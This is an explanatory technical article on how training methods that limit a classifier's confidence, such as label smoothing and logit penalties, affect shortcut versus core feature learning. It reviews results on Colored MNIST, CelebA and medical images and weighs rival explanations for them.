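# How the confidence level set in training affects whether a neural network learns shortcut or robust features

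## Training confidence and shortcut features

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each label in a fixed set, such as "cow" and "camel". Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the correct label of each training picture gets a high probability. The usual procedure keeps pushing this probability towards 100 per cent, and networks often get close to that on the training pictures. Engineers can use several common techniques to keep it lower, for example at 95 per cent. They adopted most of these techniques to raise test accuracy, but limiting the network's confidence in this way can also change which properties of the pictures it uses, and therefore how well it classifies pictures from a different source.

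Published results on this second effect are mixed. In some experiments, networks with limited confidence used more of the available evidence, and in others they used only the easiest cue.

### From logits to probabilities

For every class k the last layer of the network computes a raw score, the logit zₖ. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of class +1 is σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Multiplying z by the true label gives the margin u, which is positive when the answer is right. The network's confidence in the correct class is σ(u).

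The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Lopez-Paz (2026) calculates in *Against All Likelihood* that the loss is 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, 0.67 at 0.51, 0.71 at 0.49 and 4.6 at 0.01. Lowering the probability from 0.51 to 0.49 makes a right answer wrong but adds only 0.04 to the loss, whereas raising it from 0.51 to 0.99 removes nearly all of the loss without changing the answer.

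A hard label gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others. If the label gives class k probability qₖ and the network gives it pₖ, the gradient of the loss with respect to logit k is pₖ − qₖ. For the correct class under a hard label, the gradient is p − 1, which is still −0.05 when the network is 95 per cent confident and reaches zero only at p = 1, which no finite logits can produce. In a two-class example, a margin of 2.94 gives a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.051. Doubling the weights and bias of the last layer doubles the margin and cuts the loss to 0.0028 without changing any prediction. This is why, as Lopez-Paz notes, optimisation keeps inflating the logits after the network already classifies every training example correctly.

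### The methods

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). They worried that the pursuit of full probability causes overfitting and makes a network slow to adapt. Their remedy replaces the hard label by a mixture. With K classes and smoothing level α, the label becomes

q′ₖ = (1 − α)qₖ + α/K

Label smoothing with α = 0.1 lowered the error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, by about 0.2 percentage points. A smoothed label is the average result of replacing the original label, with probability α, by one drawn at random, so label smoothing and noisy labels are closely related.

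The confidence penalty leaves the label alone and subtracts a reward for uncertainty from the loss:

loss = −log p(correct) − βH(p), where H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

H is the entropy of the output, which is largest when all classes are equally probable. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) takes the idea from reinforcement learning, where a similar term keeps a system from settling too early on one action. The paper also shows that the method is closely related to label smoothing, because both penalise the divergence between the network's output and the uniform distribution, measured in opposite directions.

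A logit penalty acts on the scores themselves. The version called spectral decoupling comes from Pezeshki and colleagues, in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), and for two classes the loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(−u)) + (λ/2)u²

Of the methods described here, this one is the most directly relevant, because it was designed to make networks learn features they would otherwise neglect. It replaces weight decay, a much older penalty known in statistics from ridge regression. Weight decay adds (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ is the list of all the network's parameters and μ sets the penalty's strength.

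Mixup changes the pictures as well as the labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed to draw two training examples and train on a blend of both:

x̃ = m·xᵢ + (1 − m)·xⱼ and ỹ = m·yᵢ + (1 − m)·yⱼ

The weight m is drawn from a Beta(a, a) distribution. At a = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the larger of m and 1 − m averages 0.75. With smaller values of a, most blends are close to one of the two original examples. The method's stated aims were to reduce memorisation of the training data and make the network behave more smoothly between examples.

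The last method divides all logits by a number T, the softmax temperature, before applying the softmax: pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used a high temperature to make a large network's output probabilities more even, so that a small network could learn from the relative probabilities of the wrong answers.

### Target confidence as a common scale

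The strengths α, β and λ are not directly comparable, but each can be converted to a target confidence, which is the probability of the correct class at which the training loss for one example is lowest. For hard labels the target confidence is 1, which training never reaches.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's output equals the label, so label smoothing with strength α and K classes sets a target confidence of 1 − α + α/K. With two classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.95, which corresponds to a gap of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 between the two logits. With ten classes and the same α, the target is 0.91 and each wrong class gets 0.01, so the gap between the correct logit and each of the others is log(0.91/0.01) = 4.51. The gap is larger despite the lower confidence because the remaining probability is spread over nine classes. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and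 Hinton (2019) describe how smoothing pulls the gap between the correct logit and every incorrect one towards a constant that depends on α, whereas hard labels let the gaps grow and differ.

For the logit penalty, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

σ(−u) = λu

The left side is the magnitude of the cross-entropy gradient, which shrinks as the margin u grows, and the right side is the magnitude of the penalty gradient, which increases with u. The equation has no solution in elementary functions but is easy to solve numerically. The solution is u ≈ 3.36 at λ = 0.01, a confidence of about 0.97, and u ≈ 1.63 at λ = 0.1, a confidence of about 0.84.

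The confidence penalty has a similar condition. If g is the gap between the correct logit and the others, the loss is lowest where β × p × g = 1. The results are less intuitive than one might expect:

| Method and strength | Classes | Logit gap at the minimum | Target confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | any | unbounded | 1 (never reached) |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 2 | 2.94 | 0.95 |
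| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 10 | 4.51 | 0.91 |
| Logit penalty, λ = 0.01 | 2 | 3.36 | 0.97 |
| Logit penalty, λ = 0.1 | 2 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 1 | 2 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 1 | 10 | 2.10 | 0.48 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.9996 |

The two ten-class rows for the confidence penalty use settings from real experiments. Pereyra and colleagues searched for the best β on two standard image collections and found 1.0 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs). On this scale, β = 1.0 limits confidence severely, while β = 0.1 barely limits it. For label smoothing, they found that α = 0.1 worked best on both collections. Two papers that both report "a confidence penalty" may therefore have limited confidence by very different amounts.

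Two methods with the same target confidence can still differ in how strongly they lower an example's confidence once it exceeds the target. In the two-class case with α = 0.1, the gradient that reduces the margin never exceeds 0.05 under label smoothing, however large the margin becomes. Under a logit penalty, this gradient keeps growing in proportion to the margin, reaching about 1 when λ = 0.1 and the margin u is 10.

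Weight decay is not in the table because it acts on parameters that all examples share, so the confidence of any one example depends on the rest of the data. A network with a single weight shows this when the margin equals that weight, the loss is summed over the training examples, and the decay strength is fixed at μ = 0.1. With one training example, the minimum lies at a margin of 1.63, or a confidence of 0.84. With ten identical examples, the data term in the loss is ten times as large, so the minimum moves to 3.36 and the confidence rises to 0.97. With one example whose feature is twice as large, the confidence is 0.93.

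Temperature does not set a confidence target below 1. Hinton and colleagues give the gradient at temperature T as (pₖ − qₖ)/T, which under a hard label still vanishes only at p = 1. A logit margin of 2.94 gives a confidence of 0.95 at T = 1 but only 0.64 at T = 5, though training can restore the 0.95 by raising the margin to 14.7. Temperature therefore changes how large the logits must be to reach a given confidence, and how large the gradients are during training.

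Temperature applied after training cannot change the features, because the network is already fixed. Müller and colleagues trained a network on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 and then set T to 1.9, which cut the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 0.150 to 0.021. Training a network with label smoothing at α = 0.05 gave a similar gap of 0.024. The two networks are similar by this measure, but only label smoothing limited confidence during training, when it could affect what the network learned.

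Mixup's effect on confidence is harder to determine because its soft targets belong to blended pictures, which the network does not see in use. For example, a blend of 70 per cent cow and 30 per cent camel has a target of 0.7 for cow. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows that Mixup is exactly equivalent to ordinary training on transformed pictures and labels with random disturbances added to both. The effect on the original pictures depends on the data. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which Mixup fails to minimise the ordinary loss on the unmixed examples, but proves that it does minimise that loss under mild conditions. Where those conditions hold, the soft labels need not limit confidence on real pictures, so treating Mixup as label smoothing with a variable α would be a mistake.

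### Shortcut features, core features and simple features

Suppose that most of the cows in a training set stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. A network can then tell the two apart by the colour of the background. This colour is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when the data change, for example when the pictures show cows on a beach. The animal's shape is a core feature because it still predicts the label after the change. Lopez-Paz uses this example as a thought experiment, in which the network learns the rule "green means cow" and memorises the few training pictures that break it. The failure is well documented, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) cites classifiers that recognise cows on pasture but miss them in unexpected places.

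Background colour is also much easier to compute than the outline of an animal. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on features that are simple to compute even when complex ones predict the label as well or better. Among the works discussed so far, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) provides the best controlled evidence for such a bias. Its experiments used artificial datasets with two features, and independently varied how reliably each feature indicated the label (its predictivity) and how easily a network could extract it (its availability). When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, the networks favoured the more available one. With a large enough advantage in availability, they favoured it even when it was less reliable. ResNet-18, a standard image network, behaved the same way when availability depended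 only on the relative sizes of a coloured circle and a coloured square. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

A feature's simplicity does not determine whether it is a shortcut, and much of the confusion about confidence comes from equating the two. Simplicity depends on how much computation the feature requires, while being a shortcut depends on whether the feature still predicts the label when the data change. Colour, for example, is one of the simplest properties of a picture, and it is the right one for sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones. Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcuts that are not simple. A pneumonia detector learned to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, using cues such as a small metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. They also mention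 shortcuts based on high-frequency patterns that people can barely see.

Training data alone cannot show whether a feature is a shortcut or a core feature. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish drawings of stars from drawings of moons, which it could do using shape, the number of white pixels or position on the canvas. The network used position, which the researchers discovered only when they moved the drawings. A method that makes a network use additional, more complex features therefore improves robustness only if those features are the core ones. If the simple feature is the reliable one, the method may hurt robustness. *Gradient Starvation* acknowledges that when training and test data share the same dominant feature, neglecting the weaker features protects against overfitting.

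Definitions of shortcut features also vary. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) list three in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. The first, described above, covers features that fail after a change in the data. The second covers every feature whose link with the label is not causal. The third, from the study of adversarial examples, covers features that small deliberate changes to the input can overturn. A network can do well by one of these definitions and badly by another.

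### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

Accuracy on an ordinary test set does not reveal a shortcut, because the set contains the same coincidences as the training set. Researchers use two other measurements.

Worst-group accuracy is a network's accuracy on the group of test pictures where it does worst. Each group combines a label with a shortcut feature, so the groups here are cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If 95 per cent of the test pictures have the usual background, a classifier that uses only the background scores 95 per cent overall but 0 per cent in its worst group.

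The other measurement is accuracy on a test set with the shortcut reversed, so that every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. The background classifier scores 0 per cent on this set, while a classifier that looks only at the animal keeps its accuracy. If the backgrounds are random instead of reversed, the background classifier scores 50 per cent.

When a shortcut carries real information in the training data, even the best possible classifier for those data would use it to some degree. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically optimal classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1. One of the trained networks they plot has a bias of 0.53. A test with the shortcut reversed does not subtract this baseline, so its results include errors caused by reliance that was optimal for the training data.

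### What a limit on confidence could change

When training limits confidence, does the network stop after the easiest feature, or does some training signal remain for the others?

Training a network towards a confidence below 1 could either increase or reduce its reliance on shortcut features. Suppose the network classifies pictures of animals and the target confidence is 0.95. If the background alone brings every picture to exactly 0.95, the gradient is zero and nothing pushes the network to learn features of the animal, whereas hard labels would leave a small gradient indefinitely. However, hard labels can also cause gradient starvation, in which a feature that already classifies the examples confidently uses up most of the signal from which the network could have learned other features. A penalty on large logits may prevent this. A fixed target also penalises confidence above it, which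 can favour features that vary little within a class.

A small calculation shows that limiting confidence does not by itself determine whether a classifier relies on the shortcut or the core feature. In a linear classifier with two features that always agree with the label, let the shortcut be four times as large as the core feature and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent keeps the shortcut's weight four times as large too, so the shortcut supplies 16/17 of the margin throughout training. If training stops at the label-smoothing target, a margin of 2.94, the shortcut contributes 2.77 and the core feature 0.17. If training continues with hard labels to a margin of 10, they contribute 9.41 and 0.59. When the shortcut is reversed, both classifiers are wrong on every example, the first with 93 per cent confidence and the second with more than 99.9 per cent.

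Any difference in the features learned must therefore come from something this toy model lacks, such as nonlinear features that take longer to form, features whose strength varies between examples, or training pictures that contradict the shortcut. Timing seems to matter in real networks. Li and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a misleading colour, and it learned the colour quickly, while the digit's shape became dominant only later. In the same experiments, smaller training batches reduced the reliance on colour, and random noise in the pictures increased it. Researchers comparing two confidence levels have to hold such settings fixed before they can attribute a difference to confidence.

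## Penalising large logits on Colored MNIST and CelebA

Pezeshki and colleagues begin their argument for a logit penalty with a two-dimensional classification problem. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped classes of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that depended on both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, which opened a gap of 0.1 between the classes, and the network distinguished them by the horizontal coordinate alone. The new boundary ran very close to some training points, yet the network was almost certain of its answers.

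A penalty on the logits restored the curve, whereas longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to do so.

The proposed explanation is gradient starvation, in which an example adds almost nothing to the gradient once the network can classify it confidently from the horizontal coordinate, so little gradient is left for learning the vertical coordinate.

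Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term for a slightly different case, in which one feature is more frequent than another. Suppose that every example of a class contains a common feature and a fraction f also contains a rare one, and that neither feature occurs in the other class. Training stops when the network's confidence in every example of the class reaches c. Under some assumptions about the starting weights, the network's confidence in an example with only the rare feature is then at most

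σ(f × log(c/(1 − c)))

With f = 0.1 and c = 99.99 per cent, this ceiling is 72 per cent, even though the rare feature identifies the class perfectly. With c = 99 per cent, it is 61 per cent. Stopping at a lower confidence lowers the ceiling, so a logit penalty can help only if it does more than end training early.

In the same paper, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs, then trained a standard network on them. The network correctly classified 100 per cent of the altered test pictures, but only 43.2 per cent of the original ones.

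### Starvation in a linearised network

The 2020 theory replaces frequency with the strength of a feature. It treats the network as linear in its parameters, an approximation that becomes accurate for extremely wide networks because their parameters barely move during training. The margins of all training examples can then be written as

u = Aθ

where θ is the list of parameters and row i of the matrix A shows how much each parameter affects the margin of example i.

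The next step is a singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into independent directions:

A = USVᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in the space of parameters, and Pezeshki and colleagues define these directions as the network's features. The strength of feature j is the singular value sⱼ, and Uᵢⱼ is the weight of that feature in example i. If all the weights in column j are positive, feature j agrees with the label on every example. The network's response to the feature is

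zⱼ = Σᵢ Uᵢⱼuᵢ

These features are mathematical objects that may not correspond to human categories such as "colour" and "shape", so the theory applies to those categories only by analogy.

Now add weight decay of strength μ to the cross-entropy loss. Let rᵢ = σ(−uᵢ) be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class for example i. Setting the gradient to zero gives θ = (1/μ)Aᵀr, and multiplying both sides by A gives the margins at the minimum:

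uᵢ = (1/μ) Σⱼ Cᵢⱼrⱼ, where C = US²Uᵀ

The margin of each example depends on the remaining errors of all the examples with which it shares features. This is the coupling that causes the trouble. The response to feature j at the minimum is

zⱼ* = (sⱼ²/μ) Σᵢ Uᵢⱼrᵢ

If feature 1 becomes stronger, the margins of the examples that contain it rise and their errors rᵢ shrink. Those errors also support the response to feature 2, so that response can fall even though feature 2 itself has not changed. This effect is called gradient starvation. Formally, feature 1 starves feature 2 if dz₂*/ds₁² < 0.

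*Gradient Starvation* plots a case with two examples, where the columns of U are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), s₂ = 2, and s₁ ranges from 2 to 6. Solving the equations above with μ = 1, a value chosen here only for illustration, gives z₁* = 1.46 and z₂* = 0.21 when the two strengths are equal. At s₁ = 6, z₁* rises to 3.62 and z₂* falls to 0.16.

Under the general theorem, the derivative is negative for two weakly coupled features with s₁ > s₂. The theorem covers binary classification in the linearised regime, and its proof uses an approximation that is accurate when the errors rᵢ are small. It also assumes that the matrix U is close to the identity, so each feature belongs almost entirely to one example or one block of examples. A background colour shared by thousands of pictures, with thousands of exceptions, is far from this case.

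Pezeshki and colleagues derive their results by following the errors rᵢ over time instead of the parameters. They note that these dynamics may not match the path of ordinary training, although both lead to the same end point. The theory therefore describes where training ends if it runs to completion.

### How the penalty removes the coupling

With spectral decoupling in place of weight decay, the penalty summed over all examples is (λ/2)‖u‖². Written in terms of the features, this is (λ/2)‖SVᵀθ‖², so it restrains each direction in proportion to the square of its strength. Repeating the derivation gives

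uᵢ = rᵢ/λ

The matrix C no longer appears, and each margin depends only on its own example's error. Since rᵢ = σ(−uᵢ), this is the equation that converts λ to a target confidence, and it has the same solution u* for every example. The response to feature j becomes u* Σᵢ Uᵢⱼ, which depends on how consistently the feature agrees with the labels but no longer on its strength. In the two-example case with λ = 0.25, z₂* stays at 0.21 for every value of s₁.

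Informally, the argument is that a network halfway through training can reduce its loss on a difficult example either by relying more on a feature it already has or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also raises the logits of all the examples that feature already classifies well, which increases the penalty. Learning a new feature avoids much of this increase.

For C to cancel, UUᵀ must be the identity matrix, but the coupling can be larger than the theorem assumes. This requires at least as many independent feature directions as training examples, so the network must be able to fit any set of labels. It fits all the training labels at the minimum, including any wrong ones, because every example has the same positive margin there.

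### A first test on perturbed photographs

In the two-crescent problem, the network that neglected a feature had a boundary very close to its training points. If the same is true of image classifiers, small changes to an image should often change the predicted class, and a logit penalty should make this less common. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, changing each test image by up to 0.05 to try to cause a mistake.

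On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the changed pictures rose from 30.1 to 67.7 per cent with λ = 0.01, while accuracy on the original pictures stayed at about 93 per cent. On CIFAR-100, with λ = 0.05, accuracy on the changed pictures rose from 14.3 to 24.9 per cent.

These gains are large, but they do not show which features the networks used. The researchers chose λ by the average of the accuracies on original and changed pictures. They used one gradient-based attack at one size, and a stronger attack might find errors that this one missed.

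### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST has a known shortcut, the colour of the digits. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a network that recognises every digit would match only 75 per cent of the labels. Each digit is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label for 90 per cent of the pictures in one training set, 80 per cent in another, and only 10 per cent in the test set.

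Pezeshki and colleagues pooled the two training sets and trained a small fully connected network. With plain cross-entropy it scored 91.1 per cent on the training data and 23.7 per cent on the test data. With the logit penalty it scored 70.0 and 68.4 per cent. A network trained on grey digits, which could not rely on colour, scored 73.0 per cent on the test data. Invariant Risk Minimisation, a method that compares the two training sets to find features that behave the same way in both, scored 67.1 per cent. The logit penalty scored slightly higher without using information about which set each picture came from.

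To test whether the penalised network had ignored colour, the researchers removed the digits from the test pictures and left only the colour, which still pointed to the wrong label in 90 per cent of cases. Both networks scored 9.4 per cent, so both had learned the colour rule. A network that ignored colour would have scored about 50 per cent, as the one trained with Invariant Risk Minimisation did.

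The plain network was more certain than the penalised one, with an output entropy of 0.00 compared with 0.41. When the digits were present as well, the plain network still followed the colour and scored 23.9 per cent, while the penalised one scored 67.2 per cent. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that the penalised network learned both features, and that shape outweighed colour at test time.

### Why learning both features is not enough

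This explanation leaves something out, because colour is the better predictor in the training data. The following calculation does not appear in the paper. Over the pooled training data, colour agrees with the label 85 per cent of the time and digit shape 75 per cent. Given the label, the two are independent, so the best possible classifier adds up their log-odds:

- colour: log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73
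- shape: log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10

When colour and digit shape disagree, colour outweighs shape by 0.63 in log-odds. The best classifier for the training data therefore uses both features but always predicts the label that colour indicates. Its accuracy would be 85 per cent in training and 10 per cent on the test set, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed.

When colour and shape disagree, a logit penalty cannot make the network follow shape at the minimum of the loss. The label matches the colour in 65 per cent of such training pictures. The penalty depends on the logit's size, not its sign, so it makes the network less certain about these pictures but leaves colour as the better answer. This holds for any λ, as long as the network treats pictures with the same colour and digit class alike and does not memorise individual ones.

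With the penalty, test accuracy was 68.4 per cent. If the network classified every digit's shape correctly, it followed shape in about 90 per cent of the images where shape and colour conflicted, compared with about 21 per cent for the plain network. The penalised network's training accuracy was 70.0 per cent, which is 15 points below what colour alone would have achieved and far below the 100 per cent that the linearised theory predicts for a network that reaches the minimum. Training therefore did not fully minimise the penalised loss.

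The colour-only test also suggests that the network gave shape more weight than the training data justified, and that this is why it scored well on the test. If the reported entropy of 0.41 uses natural logarithms, it corresponds to a confidence of about 0.86 (log-odds of about 1.8), close to colour's actual reliability of 85 per cent. To outweigh colour, shape would have to contribute more than 1.8, although its reliability justifies only 1.10. This assumes that the contributions add together and that a picture without a digit is a fair test of the colour response, neither of which is certain.

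The result may also depend on when the penalty was applied. It was off for the first 450 of 2,000 training steps, and by then the network had presumably learned the colour rule. At that stage, most of the remaining gradient comes from the 15 per cent of pictures that the colour rule gets wrong, and in three quarters of those the digit shape agrees with the label. A penalty that shrinks the response to colour during this phase could make the network rely more on shape than on colour for a while. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the result differs so much from the minimum.

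The other possible explanation is hyperparameter selection. Pezeshki and colleagues say that they tuned every method on the test environment, which is standard for this benchmark, and that the result should be read only as a test of what the penalty can do. They add that ordinary overfitting also begins at step 450, so one might find that step without using the reversed test environment. That would determine when to start the penalty, but not what value of λ to use.

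Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) reran the experiment independently in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, and their results support both suspicions. They tried five penalty strengths and again chose the best settings on the test set. Starting from random weights, the logit penalty reached 49.8 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. After a period of plain training, for which they tried five lengths, it reached 65.5 per cent. Plain cross-entropy reached 27.3 per cent.

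They also trained a network on digits without colour, so that it started from the desired solution, and then applied the penalty at the largest strength in their search. Test accuracy fell as training went on. Across the methods they tested, Zhang and colleagues attribute the drift away from the desired solution to the colour feature, which predicts the training labels better than digit shape does. The logit penalty caused this drift even when they froze the network's internal features and trained only the last layer.

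The penalty strengths in the two papers are hard to compare. *Gradient Starvation* lists a coefficient of 0.00002, while the rerun used values from 10 to 1,000. If both penalties are averaged over the training images, the target confidence is 0.9998 in *Gradient Starvation* and 0.51 or less in the rerun. If *Gradient Starvation* instead sums the penalty over all 50,000 training images, the penalty is 50,000 times as strong, and the coefficient of 0.00002 acts like λ = 1, with a target of 0.60. Anyone who wants to reproduce the result needs to know whether the code sums or averages the penalty.

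Zhang and colleagues also built a version of the task in which shape predicts the training labels better than colour. The log-odds objection does not apply to this version, since a network that weighs both features correctly will follow shape. A classifier trained on frozen features that represented both properties scored 71.7 per cent on the test with plain cross-entropy and 81.9 per cent with the logit penalty. This is better evidence that a penalty helps a network use a neglected feature than the original benchmark, where the neglected feature is also the less reliable one.

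### CelebA and its four parameters

The task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Gender is the shortcut, because blond men make up only 0.85 per cent of the training pictures (1,387 of about 162,000). In *Gradient Starvation*, a standard image network trained with plain cross-entropy had an average accuracy of 94.61 per cent but only 40.35 per cent on its worst group. With the penalty, average accuracy fell to 91.64 per cent and worst-group accuracy rose to 83.24 per cent. Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group and requires a group label for every training picture, reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.78 per cent.

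Unlike Colored MNIST, this task has a core feature that determines the label, so a network that learned hair colour well would have no need of gender. The difficulty here lies in the penalty itself. The version that produced the result was

(λ/2)(ŷ − γ)²

where ŷ is the logit and γ a target towards which the penalty pulls it. Each class had its own λ and its own γ, which makes four parameters. The researchers chose the combination with the best worst-group accuracy: λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for one class, and λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for the other. They explain that they separated the classes because one has 5.65 times as many examples as the other.

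If γ is a target for the margin, the loss on one example is lowest at a margin of 1.91 for the larger class and 4.0 for the smaller one, which correspond to confidences of 0.87 and 0.98. The smaller class is evidently blond hair. The penalty therefore trains the network to be more confident about blond people than about dark-haired ones, which makes it more likely to answer "blond" in doubtful cases. The worst group is blond men, so its accuracy would rise even if the network's features stayed the same. The lower average accuracy is consistent with this.

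A fair comparison would give plain cross-entropy a similar correction for class imbalance, for example by shifting its decision threshold. Without one, the experiment cannot show how much of the 43-point gain came from better features.

The baseline was also weak. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison, tuning the learning rate and weight decay for every method. Plain cross-entropy then reached 72.8 per cent accuracy on the worst group in CelebA, and the logit penalty reached 81.4 per cent. The gains were similar on Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for the type of bird, and on CivilComments, where the mention of a demographic group is a shortcut for whether a comment is toxic. The paper also repeated the tuning without group labels, choosing settings by accuracy averaged over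 the classes.

| Dataset | Labels used for tuning | Worst-group accuracy, plain cross-entropy | Worst-group accuracy, logit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | class and group | 72.8% | 81.4% |
| CelebA | class only | 57.5% | 70.3% |
| Waterbirds | class and group | 70.8% | 80.5% |
| Waterbirds | class only | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | class and group | 60.1% | 69.9% |
| CivilComments | class only | 60.7% | 67.8% |

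Gains of 7 to 13 points are much smaller than the original 43, but they appear on all three datasets, even when the tuning procedure uses no information about the shortcut. That answers the most serious objection to the Colored MNIST result. But each figure averages only two runs, and in the tuned CelebA comparison the plain baseline's standard deviation was 9.4 points, which is larger than the gain. Puli and colleagues also used separate penalty settings for each class, so the concern about class imbalance still applies.

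### Uniform margins as a rival explanation

Puli and colleagues dispute that gradient starvation explains why the penalty works. Their counterexample is a linear classifier with three kinds of input: a core feature that always equals the label, a shortcut ten times as large that agrees with the label in 90 per cent of the training examples, and 298 inputs of random noise. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 training examples with plain cross-entropy, the classifier labelled all of them correctly but scored below 40 per cent on a test with the shortcut reversed. Using only the core feature would have given 100 per cent accuracy on both.

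Puli and colleagues trace this failure to a known property of cross-entropy. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, long training brings it towards the max-margin solution, the one with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A shortcut with large values needs only a small weight to reach that margin, so this solution favours it. The classifier gets the exceptions right by memorising their noise, which doesn't help on new examples. The paper proves that this happens when there are few enough exceptions, a large enough shortcut and enough noise inputs. It can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

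A logit penalty rewards a different solution, in which all margins are equal. Let w be the weight on the core feature and v the weight on the shortcut. Leaving the noise aside, an example has a margin of

- w + 10v if the shortcut agrees with the label
- w − 10v if it does not

The margins are equal only when v, the weight on the shortcut feature, is 0. With more examples than input dimensions, equal margins also force the noise weights to zero, so only the core feature remains. The logit penalty and three other losses that discourage large margins all improved on plain cross-entropy in this task.

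The later account is more general than the 2020 starvation theorem in one respect, because the penalty works in the linear example even though U is not close to the identity there, as the theorem assumes. The two accounts agree about the penalised solution, since the equation uᵢ = rᵢ/λ also gives every example the same margin. They differ on why plain cross-entropy fails. In the starvation account, the shortcut removes the gradient that the core feature needs, while in the later account, a solution that uses the shortcut has smaller weights.

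The later account also gives a clearer condition for success. Equal margins favour the core feature when that feature determines the label of every example, as hair colour does in CelebA. In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels contradict the digit, so a network that relies on shape alone cannot have equal margins. The uniform-margin argument therefore does not explain the method's best-known result, which is on Colored MNIST.

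The strong CelebA baseline may be due to its training settings. Changing the learning rate and weight decay moved the plain network's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. The best model came from a run with large values of both, after only 13 passes through the data. Its loss was about 0.4 in every group, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.67. Puli and colleagues suggest that these settings made training too unstable for the margins to grow, so ordinary training had an effect similar to a logit penalty. If they are right, some networks trained with "plain" cross-entropy also have limited confidence, and comparisons with them understate the effect of the limit.

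### Medical images

A classifier trained at one hospital is often used on images from different equipment at another, which makes medical imaging a practical test of the logit penalty. *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues, 2021) compared the penalty with weight decay on images of prostate tissue and on chest X-rays.

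The first experiment used an artificial shortcut. In a training set of 200,000 images of prostate tissue, 25 per cent of the benign images and 2.5 per cent of the cancerous ones had 16 small squares cut out of them, so a benign image was ten times as likely to have the squares. In the test set, every cancerous image had them and no benign image did. Networks trained with weight decay reached 75.2 per cent accuracy, and those trained with the logit penalty reached 83.7 per cent. A control group, trained with squares in every image so that they carried no information, reached 87.5 per cent.

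The simple penalty with a single λ had no effect. Only the version with four parameters worked, and the researchers had tuned those parameters on the test set. Small changes to them significantly reduced the accuracy. Maps of the image regions that the networks relied on showed no significant difference between the two methods.

The results on real tissue images are more convincing, because the researchers used the simple penalty and chose λ = 0.01 using separate validation data from their own hospital in Helsinki. This value limits confidence only mildly, with a target of about 0.97. The penalty improved accuracy by 0.35, 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5 percentage points on four test sets, ordered from closest to furthest from the training data. The largest gain was on images from another hospital, in the Netherlands.

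Much of that gain seems to come from differences in how the two hospitals stain their samples. When Pohjonen and colleagues adjusted the colours of the Dutch images to match the Finnish ones, the networks with weight decay improved by 7.5 points but still did worse than the penalised ones. The penalised networks also performed better on artificially blurred images, by up to 12.4 points. These tests measure whether a network still works when the images look different, not whether it has avoided a shortcut. The penalised networks also had no weight decay, so the comparison changed two things at once.

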